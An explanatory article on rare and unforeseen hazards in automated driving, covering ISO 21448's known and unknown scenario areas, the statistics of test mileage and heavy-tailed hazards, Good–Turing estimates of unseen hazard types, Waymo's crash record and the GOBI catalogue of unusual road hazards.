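# Black swan events and rare dangerous situations in automated driving

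## What makes a rare hazard known or unknown

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that fully drives a vehicle within set conditions. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply data to software that detects nearby objects, predicts how they will move, plans a path and operates the steering and brakes. The best-known vehicles with an ADS are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Nearly everything a robotaxi encounters is ordinary traffic. A small remainder is rare and dangerous, and it includes some situations that the developers did not list beforehand. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes examples from public roads in the United States. One robotaxi was following a long bus with a pivot in its middle. The software tracked the front half of the bus and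 disregarded the rear half, and the robotaxi ran into it. Another robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

Developers keep some of these hazards away by limiting where and when a system drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions they designed the system for. It covers roads, hours, weather, speeds and the state of the vehicle, such as its sensor range. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), uses a scale of automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, a human driver watches the road throughout. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system, the usual kind in robotaxis, must handle failures without human help, but only inside its ODD. A level 5 system would not be limited to an ODD.

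When a driverless vehicle cannot finish its trip safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. That may mean pulling over or, if traffic is light, stopping in the lane. Operators also employ remote staff who answer queries from the vehicle or guide it from a distance. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021), companies often have the software call these staff as soon as it detects an unusual case or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Both safeguards depend on the software recognizing that something is wrong, which Koopman and Widen judge to be harder than stopping the vehicle.

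### Black swans and the people they surprise

A disaster that nobody saw coming is popularly called a "black swan", a term that comes from the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Europeans were once certain that all swans were white, until they reached Australia and saw a black one. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) gives three criteria for such an event: it lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable.

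Few road hazards meet all three of Taleb's criteria for a black swan. His own examples include the outbreak of war in 1914 and the market crash of 1987, and a single collision seldom has consequences on that scale. The first criterion is also hard to apply because expectations differ between observers. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue's full text, Taleb calls it a severe mistake to look for an "objective" black swan that would be one for every observer. For example, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

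So a hazard is always unknown to someone in particular. On the road, at least four candidates matter.

A hazard can be unknown to everyone. For example, a type of vehicle that no company has built yet does not appear in any photograph or traffic code, and Bogdoll and colleagues point out that new objects appear on the roads all the time.

Far more often, the hazard is unknown to the developer but known to someone else. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a hypothetical collision with a pedestrian in a reflective costume. The engineers had never come across such a costume and made no allowance for it, although whoever sold it knew about it.

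Saying that a trained model "knows" something means only that its training gave it a basis for the right output. If nobody in the training images wears a certain kind of clothing, the model may fail to detect people who do, even if its engineers see such people every day.

A hazard can also be known or unknown relative to the vehicle at a given moment. Suppose the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera software misses, but the developers have ranked the camera above the lidar. The vehicle discards the correct reading, so it has the information but does not use it. Madala and Do call this an "unknown known".

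They define these categories using sets. *U* is everything there is to know, *K* is what a given person or system knows, and *N* is the rest, so *U* = *K* ∪ *N*. *K* consists of direct knowledge *D*, which the holder grasps on seeing the thing, and indirect knowledge *I*, which the holder could infer from *D*, so *K* = *D* ∪ *I*. Unknown knowns lie mostly in *I*, where the holder had the knowledge needed for an inference but failed to make it. Unknown unknowns lie in *N*, and nothing alerts the holder to them. A known unknown is something the holder has noticed but lacks the knowledge to deal with, as when monitoring software flags that a model is uncertain about its input. Of the three, a driverless vehicle can act only on known unknowns, by slowing, stopping or calling for help.

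The four kinds of ignorance do not nest inside one another. Engineers know what snow is, but they may leave it out of training for a region where it rarely falls, so the first snowfall is unknown to the vehicle. Conversely, models generalise to some degree, so one may respond correctly to an object that no engineer considered. Madala and Do argue from an imagined vehicle in a crowded city, which shows that these mismatches are possible but not how common they are.

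### From trigger to harm

An example in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, shows how a vehicle in working order can be dangerous. An algorithm detects a person on a skateboard and classifies them as a pedestrian. It then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian.

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO calls the shortcoming a *functional insufficiency*, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. In the skateboard case, no part failed, and the shortcoming can be read as a gap in the specification, because whoever wrote the speed rule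 had not allowed for upright people on wheels. Machine learning adds its own shortcomings. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) mentions unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent reactions to nearly identical inputs.

An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a *triggering condition* activates it. This is a specific feature of a situation that sets off the system's hazardous behaviour. Here it is a standing person moving at skateboard speed in view of the sensors. The detector's output omits the person, so the vehicle does not brake. A skateboarder who is in its path and cannot get clear is hurt.

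*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) refines this chain in two ways. First, it considers how long an error lasts. Missing an object in one camera frame does little damage because the vehicle can brake harder a moment later, but missing it throughout the approach leaves too little distance to stop. Second, it separates the conditions that alter what the sensors receive from those that determine whether harm follows. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not the severity of a collision, whereas road friction affects the severity but not the image. A triggering condition always acts through the system's inputs, so a slippery road is not the trigger even if it contributes to the injury of a skateboarder the detector missed.

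The example also shows that a hazard counts as known only once developers know how it arises in their system. Any engineer could have named skateboards as something found on a street, but the danger of combining them with that particular speed rule was hidden. Even a long list of unusual road users does not reveal such combinations until somebody checks each entry against the system.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

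ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two questions: whether the developers have identified the scenario, and whether it leads the system into hazardous behaviour.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The skateboarder scenario can move through most of the areas in this table. While the speed rule is in the software and nobody has noticed its effect, the scenario is in area 3, unknown and hazardous. Once a test driver has to brake for a skateboarder and an engineer reads the log, it moves to area 2, known and hazardous. The vehicle would still fail to brake, but the developers can now estimate the risk and act on it.

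Developers can improve the function or restrict its use. In ISO's 2019 example, the remedy is a separate collision-braking system with its own sensing and processing, so braking does not depend on the rule that wrongly rejected the skateboarder. Once tests show that the vehicle reliably brakes, the scenario belongs in area 1, known and not hazardous. Keeping the vehicle off streets near a skate park would also move the scenario to area 1 on paper, but the vehicle could still meet skateboarders elsewhere. The original rule would have accepted a slow skateboarder, but nobody had considered that scenario, so it was in area 4, unknown and not hazardous. ISO's 2019 edition mentions area 4 for completeness and makes no further use of it.

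A scenario that the developers had resolved may also become hazardous again without their noticing, for example if faster electric boards come on the market or a software update changes the speed rule. The current standard therefore also requires developers to plan field monitoring before release.

The size of an area in the table stands for the number of scenarios in it, not for their risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) warn in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is, so a small area 3 does not necessarily mean a safe car. Area 3 is also not simple to measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set and offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains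 after all safety measures.

Developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but they have to argue statistically about unknown ones. They choose an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and a validation target, such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and then test against that target. Meeting it supports a claim about the rate of hazardous behaviour, but the developer may still be unable to identify any of the unknown hazardous scenarios left in area 3.

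### Chance, missing knowledge and missing categories

Whether more data would help depends on the source of the uncertainty, and there are three worth keeping apart.

Some of the uncertainty about a hazard is due to chance. A pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, and not every radar pulse produces a return. More observations improve estimates of the odds, such as how often people step out at a given crossing, but they do not predict with certainty what a particular pedestrian will do in the next second. A vehicle allows for chance by keeping a safety margin, usually by driving more slowly.

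Some uncertainty about rare hazards comes from missing knowledge. Koopman and Widen describe a training set with too few people in yellow clothing. A model trained on it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The model already has a category "person", but its training data cover too little of that category's range. Adding data reduces this uncertainty if the new data include people in yellow, but another million kilometres of ordinary commuting might add hardly any of them.

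The hardest kind arises when a model lacks the right category. Koopman and Widen's example is the yellow tape that emergency services stretch across a street. A model might correctly classify it as flimsy plastic that could not damage the car. But the tape means "keep out", and if the model has no category for that meaning, more pictures of tape labelled as plastic will only make it more confident in its classification. Someone has to notice that the category is missing and add it to the specification and the labels. After that, the problem is missing knowledge, and more data helps again. Koopman and Widen present the worker and the tape as a single difficulty with machine learning, which is fair for recognition on the road, but the two need different fixes.

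These boundaries also depend on the observer. A model may detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, which looks like chance to an engineer who sees only the error rate. Madala and Do treat the cause as an unknown unknown for engineers who have not yet found and analysed that frame. Once they have, they may be able to explain some of the apparent randomness.

### Why "edge case" means several things

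Engineers talk about "edge cases" and "corner cases" more often than about areas 2 and 3. In general software engineering, an edge case often has one variable at its extreme, and a corner case has several at once. In automated driving, many people use the terms interchangeably for any unusual situation.

Bogdoll and colleagues define corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and that are scarce or absent in datasets. They also describe a type that occurs when a machine-learning model reaches its limits. This gives four criteria (rare, critical, scarce in the data, too hard for the model), and a situation can meet one but not another. In their examples, glare from a low sun is familiar but can blind a camera, while a pedestrian in costume is unusual but may be easy for a given model to detect. People disappearing behind turning cars at junctions is common,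 but it is risky because they reappear.

If a company reports that its software handles 99 per cent of edge cases, the figure means little unless readers know who collected the cases and how they chose them. If engineers chose situations the model had failed, the figure shows how many of those failures they have since fixed. If they chose rare situations, many may have been easy for the software. Either way, the collection leaves out situations that nobody has thought of. Bogdoll and colleagues see the same problem with describing corner cases as part of an operational design domain, because many of them would never have been included in the description.

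The term "edge case" causes least confusion when it is defined narrowly, as a situation that is rare or under-represented in a system's training and testing. The term does not imply that the situation is dangerous or unforeseen. Snow in a warm city, for example, is an edge case that is easy to foresee. An unknown hazardous scenario is a situation in which the system would behave dangerously and which its developers have not identified. Such a scenario may be common outside their test routes.

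### The trouble with a list of hazards

The four areas rest on an older practice in safety engineering. Engineers identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk; then they deem the vehicle safe. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object that this practice developed for vehicles with a human driver and fits driverless ones poorly. The history of ISO 21448 partly supports their objection. The 2019 edition mainly covered emergency braking and level 1 and 2 driver assistance, with a note that higher levels might need additional measures.

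A human driver used to supply whatever the list left out. Koopman and Widen name four things that now fall to the machine.

An automated vehicle has to drive in an open world. Some critics of ISO 21448 acknowledge that the standard was largely meant for this problem and that it allows for improvement after release. But they object that it still presumes developers will have found and dealt with enough scenarios to reach acceptable safety on the first day. That may be impossible if the remaining hazards are very numerous and each is very infrequent (a "heavy tail").

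An automated driving system (ADS) has to enforce the limits of its own operational design domain (ODD). Traditional safety arguments apply to a given operating environment and rely on human judgement to stay within it, as a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without a driver, the ADS must notice that it has left its ODD, which can happen suddenly, for example in a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast. A safety argument that holds only within the ODD doesn't cover this situation.

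The other two concern the vehicle's surroundings. A robotaxi that stops because its software cannot resolve a situation avoids a crash but may block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxi interference, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, and an analysis of crashes alone would miss them all. Finally, some legal and ethical limits cannot be expressed as a total amount of harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they doubt that the public would accept it.

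One proposal defines safety as meeting a set of constraints, with risk reduction as one of them. A constraint might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is near, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. Such a rule still works when the estimate is wrong, but not when the software fails to recognise the fire engine. Developers would no longer have to foresee every route to harm, but they would still have to foresee which outcomes people will refuse to accept and write constraints to prevent them.

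The current standard also covers more than the objection might suggest. In 2022, ISO extended it to every level of automation, added a chapter on the period after release, and included remote assistance where it can lead to safety hazards. The standard defines a fallback as a response to a failure, a detected insufficiency or detected hazardous behaviour. With no driver on board, an undetected insufficiency triggers no fallback, which is close to Koopman and Widen's concern. A revision had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. The published scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* still opens with the definition Koopman and Widen criticised, the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies.

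## Test miles and the hazards they miss

Developers who cannot identify a system's remaining hazards can still drive it a long way and count how often something goes wrong. Validation targets under ISO 21448 are based on such counts. The distance required is manageable for minor crashes but runs to hundreds of millions of miles for deaths, and a fleet that drives that far may still not have encountered most of its rare hazards.

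### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose that a vehicle has accidents at an average rate of *r* per mile, and that every mile carries the same small risk regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of driving *N* miles without an accident is then about e^(−*rN*). A long clean run suggests a low rate, because a vehicle with a high rate would probably have had an accident on the way. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs a run so long that a vehicle with rate *r* would get through it cleanly with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rN*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for the distance gives

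*N* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its accident rate is below a given limit, a fleet has to drive almost exactly three times the average distance between accidents at that limit without having one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies this calculation to US roads, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

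Measuring the rate precisely, or showing an improvement on human drivers, takes much longer:

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
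| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. For a reduction in deaths of only 5 per cent, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles. The benchmark death rate for human drivers also changes while the test cars are driving. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

Safety engineers already knew all of this. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND report mentions neither of two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier. But the report used a number to show the car industry why nobody could prove a low death rate by test driving before release.

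### Two fleets with the same rate

RAND's calculation counts all deaths together. If a developer repairs each hazard after encountering it, the benefit of testing also depends on how many different hazards make up the total. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two systems that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times. The second has 100,000 kinds, and the same testing reveals 1 per cent of them. Repairing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

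Suppose a "short-list" fleet faces 100 types of hazard and meets each type once per million miles on average, while a "heavy-tail" fleet faces 100,000 types and meets each once per billion miles. Both fleets meet a hazard about every 10,000 miles, so each fleet logs about 1,000 events in 10 million miles.

Over that distance, the short-list fleet meets each type ten times on average, so the chance that it has missed a given type is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The heavy-tail fleet meets each type only 0.01 times on average, so its chance of having missed a given type is e^(−0.01), about 99 per cent. In its treatment of unseen species, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same result in terms of events. With *K* equally likely types, the chance that a given one is still unseen after *n* events is about e^(−*n*/*K*).

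| After 10 million miles | Short-list fleet | Heavy-tail fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Events logged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types met at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 of 100,000 |
| Share of the risk from types not yet met | 0.005% | 99% |
| Miles between hazards after repairing every type met | most likely no hazards left | 10,100 |

The two records look the same until someone sorts the logs by type. After the repairs, one fleet is almost certainly free of its hazards, but the other is still about as dangerous as before, despite 995 successful repairs.

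More driving helps the heavy-tail fleet very slowly. The formula for *N* shows that it needs 3 billion miles for a 95 per cent chance of meeting any given type at least once. Meeting every type is an example of the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they have the whole set. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses it to calculate how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before it probably contains every category above a chosen frequency. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting every type, the short-list fleet needs about 7.6 million miles and the heavy-tail fleet about 14.5 billion. The method does not cover categories below the chosen frequency, so some of those may still be missing.

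A real fleet would presumably face a mixture of common and rare hazards. Suppose half its risk comes from 50 common types and half from 50,000 very rare ones. The rate of hazards falls by half after 10 million miles and a round of repairs, but by only about 1 per cent after the next 10 million miles and another round. A team that had seen only the first round might well expect the progress to continue. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists software reliability growth models among the most common ways of estimating the safety of automated vehicles. These models extrapolate this kind of trend in finding and correcting bugs.

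Koopman uses the term "heavy-tail ceiling" for the point where progress stalls. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that searching for unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448 may then be too expensive to carry far enough.

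### Is the tail really heavy?

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, but he was more definite by 2026. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) compares test driving to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample probably won't include a grand prize, the outcome people care about most, because the odds of winning one are about 1 in 292 million. Koopman adds that the odds of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving are roughly the same as the odds of winning the grand prize with three tickets.

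The lottery example shows that a sample can miss a rare event, but it has only one grand prize, and the ceiling argument depends on there being a great many different rare events. Koopman infers that there are many because the world is varied and combinations of ordinary things multiply quickly, which is plausible but not a measured result.

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the normal spread around that prediction. They then counted how often real vehicles deviated from the prediction by more than five times the spread. In recordings of human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China, such deviations were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as a bell curve would predict. The exact factor depends on how well the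 model estimated the spread, but a bell curve fitted to everyday driving will still badly underestimate the risk of extreme manoeuvres. Acceleration data cannot show how many kinds of hazard lie behind those manoeuvres.

### Estimating the share not yet met

A developer can learn something about that number from the test log itself. During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability of meeting something new from the things met only once. If *n* is the number of events in the log and *f*₁ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once, then

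share of events from unseen types ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

This Good–Turing estimate comes from comparing each event in the log with all the others. An event would have been new to someone who had only the others if none of them is of the same type. The share of such events is *f*₁/*n*, and the next event on the road should have about the same chance of being new.

In the heavy-tail fleet's log, about 990 types occur once and about five occur twice. The estimate is 990/1,000, or 99 per cent, which is correct. The short-list fleet has met nearly every type several times, so *f*₁ is almost certainly zero and so is the estimate. The estimate for the mixed fleet is 49.5 per cent, which is also correct. The developer does not need to know how many types exist to calculate any of these estimates.

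Dividing *f*₁ by miles instead of events gives the rate at which the fleet will meet new hazards. For the heavy-tail fleet, that is 990 per 10 million miles, or one every 10,100 miles. ISO 21448 limits a similar quantity. As quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, it requires that the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour be "sufficiently small".

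Software testers already use the idea. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated bugs and program paths as species that a tester discovers one by one. He tried the estimators in 8.2 months of computing on six open-source programs, using a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. They were reasonably accurate, even though the tool favours inputs that have recently turned up something new. That is encouraging for car developers, who also send test vehicles to places where they expect trouble. But a test fleet collects far less data than such a tool, and its software changes during testing.

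*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a type seen once may be an ordinary one that happened to turn up a single time, so the estimate tends to overstate the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect. The paper also says that the estimate never understates this chance, which is too strong for a single log. The short-list fleet has about a 1-in-220 chance of missing one of its types. The estimate would then most likely be zero, although the missing type accounted for 1 per cent of the risk.

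### How updates and a changing world break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, but road hazards often occur together. A storm that floods twenty streets may produce a hundred events of the same type in one night, and a developer learns much less from them than from a hundred events spread over a year. They also increase *n* without adding to *f*₁, so the estimate of the unseen share is too low.

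The estimate also depends on what counts as one type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested the effect of this choice on machine-learning systems. When they classified recordings from body-worn sensors by activity alone, they had 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement made 78, and a larger share of the data then fell into states with few examples. Merging states can only make coverage look better. On the road, Koopman distinguishes a pedestrian with a hand on a fixed stop sign's post from a construction worker holding up a portable stop sign. A vehicle may drive on after the pedestrian has crossed, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign round. A log that lists both as "a person next to a stop sign" would show only a common, well-tested situation.

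The formula counts only events that were logged. If a vehicle does something dangerous and neither its software nor a person notices, the event adds nothing to *f*₁ or *n*. The basic formula also gives a scraped bumper and a death the same weight. Pal and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each state by its severity, which works for states that engineers have listed but have rarely seen. It doesn't work for a hazard nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign it a severity.

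Software updates are the most serious problem for evidence from test miles. A repair is meant to remove a type of hazard, but an update can also add new types or bring old ones back. In the discussion in which Ladkin criticised RAND, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, put updates at the top of a list of threats to conclusions drawn from mileage, writing that each one "potentially invalidates previous experience". Strictly, only miles driven on the current version count as evidence. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, says its vehicles drive millions of miles per week. If a company of that size updated its software weekly, each version would gather roughly the mileage that RAND's table gives for a claim about injuries, and about a hundredth of the mileage it gives for a claim about deaths.

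Resetting the mileage count to zero after every update would be too pessimistic, because most of the software usually stays the same and developers rerun old tests. But how much of the old mileage still counts is a judgement about what the update changed, and cannot be determined from the mileage alone.

Koopman next lists changes in the surroundings. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, so its crash comparison includes none. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a human specialist in Denver, where it regularly snows in winter. A Good–Turing estimate based on a log from Phoenix would give the chance of meeting something new in Phoenix, not in Denver.

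### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Waymo responds to the argument from rare hazards by citing its crash record. It argues that its crash rates would not be so far below those of human drivers if its software could not handle many of the difficult situations people face.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crashes with any reported injury occurred 0.67 times per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent below the benchmark, at about three instead of the expected 58 or so. This difference is far too large to be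 due to chance.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo researchers, found an 85 per cent reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023. The figure has barely changed since, although the fleet has driven 38 times as far and used many versions of the software.

The choice of human baseline, another of Koopman's threats, mainly affects how large the reduction is, not whether there is one. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90 per cent below the San Francisco benchmark and 66 per cent below the Phoenix one. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman objects to comparing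 new robotaxis with a human fleet that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles partly answers this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. It found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has so far been much safer than human driving in the same places, as measured by injuries. Waymo pools data from all its software releases to reach this result and defends the practice as usual in vehicle safety research. It also distinguishes the effect of the service to date from the safety of a new release, which it assesses separately before deployment. Koopman's objection to pooling applies mainly to judging a new release from pooled data.

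Waymo says that it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. Its mileage is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths and software that does not change. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over the same distance, which is a small number to compare against.

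Showing that automated driving is safer may take fewer miles than RAND's 11 billion, which assumes a 20 per cent improvement. If automated driving cut deaths by 80 per cent, about as much as Waymo has cut injuries, some 580 million miles would give an 87 per cent chance of showing that its death rate is below the 2013 benchmark. Waymo would reach that distance by a little more than doubling its recorded mileage.

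### How a severe hazard can hide behind a good average

Even a firm result on deaths would be an average, which can be good while a severe hazard remains undiscovered. If a fleet with Waymo's record also had five unknown flaws, each causing one death per billion miles, together they would cause one death per 200 million miles, nearly half the human rate in 2013. The fleet would still have about a one-in-four chance of driving 271.3 million miles without any of the five causing a death. If one or two of them did, serious crashes would rise from three to four or five, still more than 90 per cent below the figure for human drivers.

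Waymo's argument from its crash rates therefore holds for situations its cars meet regularly. Waymo gives the examples of pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The crash rates are little evidence of how the cars would handle situations the fleet has met once or never.

The company also cites simulations as evidence on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a hazard peculiar to automated vehicles would not appear in the set, because no human driver ever crashed that way.

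The average also hides differences between known hazards. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96 per cent below the benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48 per cent below it and make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic a "risk hot spot", and he includes incidents in which nobody was hurt. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to a count of crashes, and neither do the robotaxis that got in the way of San Francisco's emergency responders.

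## Listing unusual hazards before they occur

A test fleet finds only the hazards it encounters, and if the tail of rare hazards is heavy, the fleet will never encounter most of them. Engineers can also try to work out hazards in advance, starting from a list of what exists on and around roads. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes a method for this, called GOBI, and presents a catalogue of more than 300 hazardous conditions.

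### From a manhole to an exploding manhole

GOBI combines an ontology with guidewords. An ontology is an organised vocabulary for some part of the world. Each entry has a definition and links to other entries, which show, for example, that a dump truck is a kind of truck and a cover is part of a manhole. Czarnecki's ontology includes roads, signs, vehicles, people and animals, but also things that only occasionally affect traffic, such as buildings, power lines, festivals and aircraft.

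A guideword prompts an engineer to think of how an ordinary thing could become dangerous. Safety engineers already use guidewords in hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), where they apply words such as "more", "less" and "late" to parts of a design. For example, they might apply "more" to the flow in a pipe and consider what happens if too much comes through. Czarnecki applies guidewords to the world outside the vehicle, which requires a more varied list of nearly 100 entries, including "exploding", "unsecured", "misleading" and "pranking".

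The method has five steps. To analyze a manhole, for example, engineers first enter "manhole" in the ontology as part of the road. Second, they combine it with each guideword and discard the many pairs that make no sense, such as a fatigued manhole. The pairs they keep include "unsecured manhole", meaning an open one, and "exploding manhole".

Third, they analyse each remaining hazard, such as a manhole explosion. Gas from smouldering cable insulation or a leaking main can collect in a manhole and ignite. The explosion may overturn a car, drive the manhole cover through its floor or throw the cover tens of metres into the air and onto traffic. The explosion also leaves an open hole in the road, and nearby drivers may brake or swerve. Smoke sometimes rises from the vents for minutes beforehand, so an automated vehicle should detect the smoke, keep its distance and watch for a falling cover.

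New York City's fire department sent out crews for nearly 4,000 exploding manholes between 2009 and 2018, about one a day. A developer working elsewhere might never have heard of this hazard.

The fourth step is to search the internet for recordings of the hazard from dashcams, doorbells, phones and traffic cameras, and to check them against news reports in case they are fake. In the fifth step, annotators note the place, the road conditions and the seconds during which each hazard is visible. The recordings often show other hazards, which engineers add to the catalogue along with any new ontology entries and guidewords. The catalogue has 11 manhole conditions, including a bouncing cover and a pedestrian climbing out.

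### What the catalogue covers

The catalogue lists 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About 100 came from the first round of combining guidewords with the ontology, in which the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped propose candidates. The other 250 or so came from the recordings.

Czarnecki reports no formal test of coverage, but these numbers give a rough idea of how much the first round missed. They are imprecise because the list mixes unusual hazards with everyday offences such as tailgating, and divides some hazards more finely than others.

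Hazards may be missed partly because there are so many combinations. An ontology with 300 elements and a list of 98 guidewords would give 29,400 pairs, and someone has to pick out the ones worth analysing. Some guidewords are also very broad. "Unusual" fits almost any rare hazard in hindsight, but an engineer who reads "unusual pedestrian" may not think of pedestrians on stilts, on pogo sticks or in costume, which have separate entries in the catalogue.

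A better test would take new recordings that were not used to build the catalogue and count how many show a hazard it lacks. Even that would only measure how well the catalogue covers what people choose to upload. Czarnecki considers this bias useful, because people share striking events and far more private cars than robotaxis have cameras. But he warns against using the collection to estimate how often hazards occur. For example, videos of people riding on the outside of moving cars are easy to find, while hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake from a car on a bridge.

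The collection also reflects where the recordings come from. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of road scenes from Bangladesh, has categories for rickshaws, roadside markets and unpredictable stops by gas-powered three-wheelers, none of which has its own entry in Czarnecki's list. The lack of separate entries matters little for a robotaxi in Phoenix, and Czarnecki says hazards need to be considered in relation to a particular operational design domain (ODD).

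A more serious gap for robotaxis is that most of the recorded situations involve human drivers. The catalogue has no entry for articulated buses, which are ordinary to human drivers, although a robotaxi has hit one.

Another guideword method starts from the vehicle's own manoeuvres. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a thesis written with Volkswagen, uses guidewords such as "too late" and "falsified" to turn a correct manoeuvre into a wrong one. Experts then ask what in the scene could make the software do that. In one scene from Hamburg, a car should pass a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane. If it stopped instead, the car behind might hit it. The experts suggested that the software might misread a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist was about to pull out, or that the slope of the road might produce a phantom object on the radar.

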